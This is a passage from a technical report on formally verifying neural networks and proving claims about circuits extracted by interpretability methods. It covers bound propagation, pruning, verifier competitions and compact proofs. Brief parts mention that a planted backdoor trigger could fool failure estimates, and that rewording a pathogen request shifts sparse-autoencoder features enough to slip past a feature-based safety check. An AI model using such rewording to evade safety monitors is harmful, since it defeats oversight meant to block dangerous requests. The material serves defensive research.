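−0.56 × (3.57 × (a − 0.41) × (b − 0.41) − 0.61) + 0.17a + 0.10b + 0.07b

The last two terms are separate because two attention heads each fetched b. After rounding, standard algebra software reduced the formula to a + b − 2ab. If both bits are 1, for example, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Zhang and colleagues could also remove much of this redundancy during training by penalising large weights in the final step.

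Changing the network's design also changed the algorithm it learned. To find the larger of two numbers, a network with MLPs learned the formula b + ReLU(a − b), while one without MLPs learned an attention rule that selects the larger number and copies it. Both are correct, so the recovered program depends on which parts the network has. Restricting attention to one position at a time also makes some simple algorithms harder to implement. The program for finding the most frequent character averages over the whole string in a single line, but a Discrete Transformer may need more layers for that kind of calculation as the string gets longer.

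## Are simplified networks easier to verify directly?

Michaud and colleagues proved that the program they extracted from a network adds binary numbers correctly, but their proof did not cover the network itself. Tools called verifiers prove things about a network directly. Simplifying the network can make verification much easier, but the number of weights matters less than the number of neurons that can switch on or off.

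### What a verifier has to prove

A verifier needs a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the problem in a form that amounts to one question:

is there an allowed input x for which the output f(x) is forbidden?

Such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

The property researchers study most is robustness. For an image classifier, the allowed inputs are all images that differ from a given photo by at most a small amount, ε, in each pixel. The forbidden outputs are those in which a wrong class gets the highest score.

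The three-neuron network from the start of the report shows how a proof works. It computes a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), and outputs their sum. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.15 when both inputs are between 0.5 and 0.6. This is true because, for these inputs, the output is the distance between them, which is at most 0.1.

Bound propagation tries to prove this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

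| | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| b | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| c | −1 to −0.8 | 0 |
| Output | | 0 to 0.2 |

The upper limit of 0.2 is too high to prove the property. It comes from treating a and b as if both could be 0.1 at once, which would require each input to be larger than the other.

A neuron is stable if it is always on or always off for the allowed inputs. Neuron c is stable because it is always off. Neurons a and b are undecided, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If a is on, x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so b is zero and the output is at most 0.1. If a is off, the output is just b, which is also at most 0.1, so the property holds in both cases.

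### Why the search can explode

Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. Ten undecided ReLUs have up to 1,024 on/off patterns, and 20 have up to 1,048,576.

Verifiers rarely need to check every pattern. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes the usual method, branch and bound, which splits one ReLU at a time and recalculates the bounds. If the new bounds rule out every forbidden output, the verifier can drop that whole branch. One split may also settle other neurons. In the example, splitting on neuron a also settled neuron b. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) introduces a verifier that looks for neurons that become stable this way during a proof.

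The worst case remains bad. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast on every network.

### How redundancy spoils a bound

Surplus neurons can make a bound much too loose. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1

The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic, the simple kind of bound propagation used above, calculates that each term is between 0 and 1, so their difference is between −1 and 1. It doesn't track that the two terms are the same. If we delete the redundant pair, the bound becomes exact.

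More advanced verifiers pass along linear formulas instead of plain ranges. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never below x/2 and never above (x + 1)/2. Subtracting the lower formula from the upper one gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½

and, by the same reasoning, y ≥ −½. This range is half as wide but still not exact. To get the exact answer, the verifier has to split on whether x is positive. A network with 20 such pairs, each with a different input, could require 20 splits and up to 1,048,576 cases, all to show that the pairs do nothing.

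Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, use this effect to make verification harder on purpose. Their tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable neurons. For example, if a neuron's value z is always between 1 and 3, we could replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

This always equals z, but it contains two undecided ReLUs where there were none. So how hard a network is to verify depends on both the function it computes and how its weights implement that function.

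### Training networks that are easier to verify

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) tested simplification on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They started with adversarial training, then added a penalty on large weights, which pushes many weights towards zero. Next they deleted small weights, and then some of the ReLUs.

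| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 19% | 2,970 s |
| Plus penalty on weights | 99.0% | 82% | 22 s |
| Plus deleting small weights | 99.0% | 89% | 12 s |
| Plus deleting ReLUs | 98.9% | 92% | 6 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, and the verifier had up to an hour for each. It had two minutes per image for the other rows. The longer limit favours the unsimplified network, but simplification still helped greatly. It lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

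Xiao and colleagues then trained networks to have more stable neurons. For each neuron, they calculated lower and upper bounds on its value before the ReLU and added this penalty:

−tanh(1 + lower bound × upper bound)

The product of the bounds is negative if they are on opposite sides of zero, which makes the penalty larger. The penalty is almost 1 for bounds of −2 and 2, and almost −1 for bounds of 1 and 3. Adding it made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Xiao and colleagues note that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are undecided, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all undecided.

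Verifiers have improved so much that these speeds are now of historical interest, but the idea is still in use. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues train neurons to stay in the same state for similar inputs. They report that their networks remain verifiable as ε grows, while networks from competing methods do not.

### Does pruning help?

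Interval arithmetic gives a simple reason to expect pruning to help. If each input to a layer can vary by r in either direction, an output can vary by up to

r × the sum of the absolute values of its input weights

Deleting a weight reduces this sum, so the range gets narrower. It may also turn some undecided neurons into stable ones.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this on several image datasets in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of ten kinds of object, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Certified training, used in the last two rows, directly improves the provable bounds.

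| Network | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Proved correct and robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 s |
| Adversarial training, 3% of weights left | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 s |
| Adversarial training, 35% of channels left | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 s |
| Certified training, unpruned | 54.1% | Not reported | 43.0% | 7 s |
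| Certified training, 13% of weights left | 61.0% | Not reported | 50.1% | 7 s |

With adversarial training, pruning let the verifier prove many more images robust but greatly reduced accuracy. It did not necessarily make the network more robust. The verifier may run out of time and the attack may miss some counterexamples, so the true share of robust images is between the share proved robust and the share that withstood the attack. That range was 1.5% to 68.6% for the unpruned network and 23.5% to 55.4% for the network that kept 3% of its weights.

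The loss of accuracy varied. On photos of house numbers, a similar pruned network lost only 2.5 percentage points of normal accuracy, while the share of proved images rose from 2% to 31%. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to stability, because a network with only stable neurons is linear and can't represent complicated functions.

Pruning improved both accuracy and provability in networks with certified training. But certified training helped provability more than pruning did, since even unpruned networks with certified training yielded more proofs than any pruned network with adversarial training. The gains from pruning are probably slightly overstated, because Li and colleagues tested many pruned versions on the same 200 images and reported the best.

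*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of networks that control simulated robots, proves that deleting weights without further training can only improve a certain guarantee about how much the output can change. This result is limited, because a network with no weights left would have a perfect guarantee and be useless. In the experiments, one robot became more robust until about 40% of the weights were gone, after which its normal performance suffered. Another robot's robustness collapsed when more than 50% were gone.

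Even among unpruned networks, wider ones are sometimes harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of image classifiers with wider versions of the same design. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller of two values of ε, it ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the normal network and 14.3% for the wider one. With the larger ε, both figures were about 1.3%.

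### Do fewer bits make a proof easier?

Quantisation simplifies a network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. In the extreme case, a binarised network, each weight is either +1 or −1. Verifying a network is difficult because the weights are fixed but there are many possible inputs. Binarisation greatly reduces the number of possible networks, but this doesn't by itself reduce the number of possible inputs.

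A short construction shows that binary weights do not remove the worst case. Let +1 mean true and −1 mean false, and let each neuron output the sign of its sum. The neuron

sign(a + b + c + 2)

is −1 only if a, b and c are all −1, so it computes "a or b or c". Changing a weight to −1 adds a "not". A final neuron can check whether m such statements are all true by computing the sign of their sum minus (m − 1). Finding out whether this network can ever output +1 means solving a Boolean satisfiability problem, which is a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

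Verification is hard in the worst case, but not every example is hard. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 Boolean problems, each with up to 100 variables, encoded in ordinary ReLU networks. Four verifiers solved all 100 in 2026.

The same competition included binarised networks that recognise traffic signs. The best verifier found counterexamples for 36 of 45 properties, proved none, and could not decide the other nine within eight minutes each. This mostly shows that the networks were not robust, because no verifier can prove a property that has a counterexample. The competition had no full-precision version of these networks for comparison, so we can't tell how much binarisation affected the difficulty of verification.

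Rounding can also make quantised networks harder to verify. Most verifiers treat numbers as infinitely precise, but rounding is part of what these networks compute. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that tools that model the exact bits can handle only much smaller problems.

### Replacing a network with a decision tree

Another option is to distil a network into a decision tree and verify the tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a method for networks that choose actions, such as moves in a game. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes its steps:

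1. Play the game with the current tree and record the situations that come up. The first round uses the network instead.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would choose.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones, then draw a sample that favours situations where a mistake is costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After several rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes can lead to situations the network would never have reached.

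The weight of a situation in step 3 is the value of playing well minus the value of the worst action. If the network predicts a score of 10 from playing well and 2 after the worst action, the weight is 8. If it predicts 9 after the worst action, the weight is only 1.

A tree is easy to verify because each endpoint covers a simple region of inputs and always gives the same action. Verifying a property of a single decision in a tree with 1,000 endpoints means checking only 1,000 cases. Verifying a property of a whole game also requires a model of how the game responds. The VIPER paper, for example, proves that one of its trees never loses a toy version of the video game Pong.

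A verifiable tree may still be unreadable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER can grow trees too deep for a person to follow. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from an older method, but don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. The proofs also apply only to the tree, so the tree has to run in place of the network.

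### What verifiers can handle now

The winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bounds that it adjusts automatically. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
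| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controllers, over all allowed states | 1,000–4,000 | About 90 seconds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifiers for small photos | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a large photo classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The collision-avoidance problems show how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first studied them, they took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

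Network size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the largest of these vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG16 property. However, some of the VGG16 problems allowed only a single pixel value to change, and the transformer benchmark's organisers had removed its easiest problems. By contrast, the controllers' properties had to hold across the entire range of allowed states, but the controllers had at most six inputs.

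Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. These results are hard to check because the benchmark's creators had removed images with known counterexamples. A verifier that always returned "proved" might therefore go undetected. ACT also returned ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) partly addresses this problem by building test networks for which the correct verification result is known from a mathematical proof.

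Transformers are hard to verify because attention multiplies activations together and uses exponentials, so splitting ReLUs is not enough. The benchmark makes them easier to verify by replacing LayerNorm with a step that doesn't recalculate its scale for each input. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed tighter bounds and used them to prove many properties that earlier methods could not.

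*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether a much larger transformer, GPT-2 Small, still predicts the same next token when the numbers representing a short text change slightly. For one size of change, 40% of 50 samples passed. This is useful evidence but not a strict proof, because the method relies on a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. They found no errors with a factor of 2, but some with a factor of 1.5, which let 54% pass.

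Memory also limits verification. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard verifiers have to fit their matrices on a single graphics chip. They adapted methods for training large models to get around this limit.

### Are easily verified networks also readable?

Some simplifications help both verifiers and people. For example, removing a pair of neurons that cancel each other out tightens a verifier's bounds and makes the network less misleading to a reader. In other cases, making a network easier to verify conflicts with making it easier to read.

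If every neuron in a CIFAR-10 classifier is stable for all small changes to a photo, the network is a single linear function of those changes, and a verifier can check it almost immediately. But with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the function has 30,720 coefficients, so few people would call it a readable algorithm.

Readable neurons are often useful because they are not stable. In Gao and colleagues' sparse transformer, the neuron that detects opening quotes is informative because it is on for some tokens and off for others. If the allowed inputs include both kinds of token, a verifier has to consider both states. A circuit with only a few such neurons would still have few cases to check, but its attention head would remain difficult to verify.

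Having few inputs can also make a network easier to verify without making it any clearer. One VNN-COMP benchmark has networks with up to 67 million weights, many of them zero, but only two inputs. Several verifiers solved all 32 problems. With two inputs, a verifier can divide the range of allowed values into small squares and check each one, instead of splitting thousands of ReLUs.

Pruning made more proofs possible for Li and colleagues, but it did not shrink the circuits in Zhang's vision transformers. The two studies used different networks and pruning methods, so a fair test would measure circuit size and how much can be proved in the same models. Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense transformers are obvious candidates, although both would probably be hard to verify with current tools. Someone who already understood a model's circuit might be able to prove more about the model with less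 searching.

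## Can an extracted mechanism support a proof about the original network?

Someone who knows how a network works might be able to prove something about it without most of the search that a verifier would need. The proof would apply to the network itself as well as to the algorithm extracted from it. Researchers have written such proofs for a few very small networks. Larger networks are harder because they never match their explanations exactly, and a proof has to account for every difference.

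### Replacing sixteen million checks

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layers. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so running a transformer on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. This brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, operations.

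In these networks, the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 12, 40, 43, 7, the head therefore gives 43 about 40 times as much attention as the next-largest number, 40, and 98% of the total.

To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote a program that calculates a lower limit on a network's accuracy from its weights. They proved that this limit holds for any weights. If the explanation is wrong for a particular network, the limit will be low but still valid.

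The longer of the two main kinds of proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. For example, to show that the network is right on 5, 20, 61, 33, the proof only needs to check simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 5, 5, 61, 33 and 20, 20, 61, 33. The order of the other numbers hardly affects the network's output, so the proof assumes the worst order.

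A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. It also calculates the worst case for different parts of the network separately.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for cancellation | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

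The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter but loses far more, leaving 29.8% of inputs without a guarantee. The networks may still answer those inputs correctly, but the shorter proof can't establish it.

The last row shows how calculating worst cases separately can weaken a proof. Suppose one part of a network adds between 0 and 100 to a score, depending on one of the input numbers, and another part subtracts almost the same amount. The total is always close to 0, but adding the two worst cases gives about −100. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before calculating the worst cases, which doubled the accuracy they could prove.

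They also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 output scores on every input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proof about 8,000, so the shorter proofs rely on more understanding of the network. Proofs of the same length usually gave better results when the explanation fit the network better, meaning that its attention followed the simple rule more closely.

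### A proof as a test of an explanation

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs.

In the proposed explanation, a typical circuit represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each rearrangement of the objects permutes these points, and the circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. If a network worked exactly like this, its score for each answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the right one. One run would then be enough to check all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements.

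Real networks only approximate this design, so the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer is ahead of the others in the idealised version.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network could reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the right answer is 5 points ahead in the idealised version and the real network can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If it could reduce the lead by up to 6, the proof can't count that input as correct, even if the network gets it right.

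For 100 trained networks, the proofs guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds each, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. They guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. For the 55 networks without this mismatch, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

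An earlier explanation, by Stander and colleagues, gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. They had supported it with experiments that changed the networks' internal values. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that could not work as the explanation described, and the results still supported it. Passing such tests is therefore weaker evidence for an explanation than a good proof. A guarantee of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, though, because someone might find a better way to turn it into a proof.

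Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled the MLP layer of networks that use the Pizza algorithm for clock arithmetic. Earlier researchers had checked what this layer does by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons work like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total area is close to

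⅔ × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum of a and b. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so the width of each rectangle limits its error. Adding up these limits gives a guarantee for all values of a, b and c without running the network on any of them.

For the network the researchers studied most closely, the real error was 3–5%, but the proof could guarantee only an upper bound of 48–70%, depending on which of the network's circles they examined. The bound is loose because the proof treats every rectangle's error as adding to the total, although overestimates in some places partly cancel underestimates in others. The researchers did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The guarantee also covers only how well the layer approximates the formula, not how often the whole network is right.

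The same analysis found that most neurons in Pizza networks also carry a weaker signal for a second circle, with twice the main circle's angle between consecutive numbers. This signal helps most when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the main circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. Deleting it as noise would remove a useful correction, which casts doubt on the idea that extra circles in these networks are mostly leftovers from training.

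### Why small errors ruin short proofs

Gross and colleagues tried to shorten their proofs further by simplifying each of the matrices that determine attention. Each simplified matrix was close to the original. But when they allowed for the errors combining in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

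Errors can grow quickly in a network with many layers. Suppose an explanation of a ten-layer network is wrong by at most 0.01 in each layer, and each layer can triple any error it receives:

error after a layer ≤ 3 × error before it + 0.01

The limit is 0.01 after the first layer, 0.04 after the second and 0.13 after the third. After ten layers it is

0.01 × (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹) ≈ 295

If the layers passed errors on without enlarging them, the limit would be only 0.1. If the errors also pointed in unrelated directions, their typical total would be about 0.03.

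The real error could reach 295 only if every layer's error pointed in exactly the direction that later layers enlarge most. This may be extremely unlikely, but a proof has to cover this case unless someone shows it can't happen. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't line up this way.

Another obstacle is that people have had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a replacement network that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one list of features. The limit on the error grows from layer to layer, as in the example above.

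Much of the new error in each layer comes from features interacting inside neurons. If one feature adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 1, the neuron outputs 1. Calculating the features' effects separately would give 2 + 0 = 2. The proof therefore follows only the strongest feature in each neuron and treats the others as a source of error.

In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts on average for 30% of the total size of a neuron's inputs. Training with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 80% but also increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, the reconstructions preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as they did without the penalty. The method can give useful guarantees for a single MLP layer but not yet for a whole model.

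### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but concluded that provable guarantees are unrealistic for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimates called heuristic explanations instead. These treat the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has found a connection. Similarly, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1 in 10 is the best estimate unless someone finds a pattern.

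For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, Gabriel Wu drafted a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the cubic proof. It estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its accuracy estimates were much closer to the networks' real accuracy than the proven limits were.

An estimate has no proof to show how good the explanation behind it is, so ARC measures this with surprise accounting, the method behind the 40-bit total for the ten-parameter network described earlier:

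total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads. The total falls as the explanation improves:

| What the explanation includes | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
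|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves are related | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so each "true" counts as log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, instead of 1. The pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the total, but it makes the last step possible. Together, the patterns imply that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. For any input, one half outputs "true", so the final OR gate does too.

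In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but the weaker ones are not. The totals also depend on which circuits we consider possible. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as one bit only if we assume beforehand that it was equally likely to be an AND.

Without a proof, an estimate can be badly wrong with no warning. In the earlier example of a network that fails only when three rare conditions all hold, the estimate of 1 in 10¹⁸ depends on the conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger causes all three at once, the real failure rate could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. Someone who planted a backdoor would create this kind of hidden connection. A proof would not assume independence, so its limit on the failure rate would be true, though it might be too loose to be useful.

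ARC hopes to reduce this risk by searching thoroughly for structure and developing the explanation while the network is training. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of research, the goal is now to certify that the estimates are at least as accurate as sampling. Such a certificate would restore some of the lost assurance, but an accurate estimate of how often a network fails doesn't prove that it never will.

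### Running a circuit and its network side by side

A less ambitious goal is to prove that a circuit gives nearly the same outputs as its network. Hadad and colleagues do this by combining the two into one larger network with a shared input. In the copy that represents the circuit, they fix every node outside the circuit at a constant value, usually zero. They then give a verifier the question

is there an input in this region for which the two outputs differ by more than δ?

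In the three-neuron example from the start of the report, the outputs of the network and the circuit differ by the value of neuron c, which the circuit leaves out. For inputs between 0 and 1.1, a verifier could prove that the outputs differ by at most 0.2, but it would find a counterexample for a limit of 0.1.

To find circuits in image networks, Hadad and colleagues tried removing one node at a time. They kept a removal only if the remaining circuit still agreed closely enough with the network. In one version of the search they checked this on sample images, and in the other they required a proof for all small changes to those images. They then tested both kinds of circuit on the full regions:

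| Images | Nodes, sampled | Regions where sampled circuits held | Nodes, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits held on 100% of the regions and were only 2% to 26% larger than those found with samples. But finding each one took thousands of times as long as the search with samples, which needed about a third of a second or less. Circuit sizes are not comparable across rows because a node is a single neuron in the digit network and a whole image filter in the others.

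Fixing the other nodes at zero is an arbitrary choice, so a further test lets them take any values they could have for inputs in the region. Circuits found by fixing the other nodes at zero or at average values held in only 33% to 63% of cases. Certified circuits of similar size always held, but each one took about 90 minutes for the small photos.

This test rules out circuits that work only because the deleted nodes happen to have particular values, one of the problems Drori's work on sparse transformers revealed. But it compares only outputs, so a certified circuit could represent information differently from the full network. The proofs also cover only small regions around particular images.

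*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the search would find the same circuit if someone edited a limited number of examples in the dataset. The method randomly deletes examples to see how much the result depends on them, and makes no decision about components that are too uncertain. This guards against circuits that depend on a handful of examples, but a stable circuit may still be unfaithful to the original network.

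### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers want circuits to be as small as possible, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six nodes using XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two identical signals therefore cancel. The nodes are:

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | 0 |

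Nodes 2 and 3 cancel, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the network simply outputs x₂. Circuits of four different sizes compute this correctly and are minimal in some sense:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the nodes breaks the circuit | Nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
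| Subset-minimal | Removing any node or group of nodes breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer nodes | Node 1 |

The locally minimal circuit contains two useless nodes, 2 and 3. Removing both does no harm, but removing only one breaks the circuit because nothing then cancels the other's effect. A search that removes one node at a time can therefore stop with both still in the circuit. Similarly, two ReLU neurons that cancel each other both look important when each is deleted alone.

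Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass of this search always finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding nodes to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This rule fails for the XOR network, because adding node 2 to node 1 gives the wrong answer. They also prove that the rule holds for circuits that pass both of their robustness tests, under certain conditions on the values the other nodes can take.

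Circuits that meet stricter definitions of minimality take more work to find. In a 2025 study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced quasi-minimal circuits as an easier goal. For a network with 1,000 nodes, finding one takes roughly 10 checks. Trying to remove each node once takes 1,000 checks, and repeating this until the circuit is locally minimal can take up to about a million. Finding the smallest circuit by trying every possibility would take about 10³⁰ checks, even for a network with only 100 nodes. Each check may be a slow verification problem.

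When adding nodes can't break a circuit, there is a shortcut for finding a lower limit on circuit size. Suppose removing nodes 1 and 2 together always makes a network's circuits fail. Every faithful circuit must then contain at least one of them. If the same is true of nodes 2 and 3, and of node 4 by itself, the smallest selection that includes a node from each group is 2 and 4, so every faithful circuit must have at least two nodes.

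Finding the smallest selection is NP-complete, but existing software can often solve it. Hadad and colleagues looked for such groups of up to three nodes and used them to calculate lower limits on circuit size. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched the limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass the same tests. Published circuit sizes usually come without such a proof.

### Certifying replacement networks in language models

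Researchers often study language models through replacement networks. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream from a short list of active features, and a transcoder reproduces the output of an MLP layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how rewording a sentence without changing its meaning affects these features.

In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen indicated the biological meaning of "culture". After a small change in wording, they indicated workplace culture instead, so a safety check based on those features would have let the reworded request through.

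The researchers measured how many of the 20 strongest features survived a rewording chosen to disrupt them. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the average overlap was equivalent to about 11 of the 20 features after one word was changed to a synonym, and about 5 after a full paraphrase. For the transcoder, the figures were about 18 and 14. The replacement networks explain only part of the change, because even a one-word change altered the original model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

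Ladner and Althoff therefore also checked how closely the replacement networks match the model. They call a replacement network δ-equivalent to the part it imitates if, for every activation in a given set,

the largest difference between any entry of the two outputs ≤ δ

A verifier proves an upper limit on the smallest possible δ, while a search for bad inputs gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so imprecise verification does not fully explain the growing mismatch.

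Retraining the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty based on the verifier's limit reduced the proven upper limit by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9.

Even so, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would remain in the top 20 after a rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2 itself. This is plausible, but more features may remain than the verifier could prove. Even a high number would not be enough, because an autoencoder that always showed the same harmless features would keep all 20 and reveal nothing about the model.

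The guarantee also assumes that each layer's input stays within a set estimated from samples. Ladner and Althoff built this set by recording the activations that sample rewordings produced at each layer, then including everything in between. Another rewording might produce activations outside the set, and the guarantee would not apply to it. Avoiding this assumption would require following the activations from every allowed rewording through the earlier layers, which current verifiers can't do for a whole language model.

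They propose to close this gap by proving that each block's outputs always fall within the set assumed for the next block. For the layer 6 autoencoder, the current sets are about five times too small. Even if this worked, a faithful replacement network might still have no feature for a dangerous concept that the model represents.

### Certificates for recorded inputs

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies individual blocks of language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. It records the activations that a set of prompts produces, then measures how closely an extracted version of each block reproduces them. The certificate contains these measurements and digital fingerprints of the files, so others can repeat the calculation. An extracted block typically passes if it closely reproduces the original block's output for at least 94% of the recorded tokens and meets a similar requirement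 for the loss.

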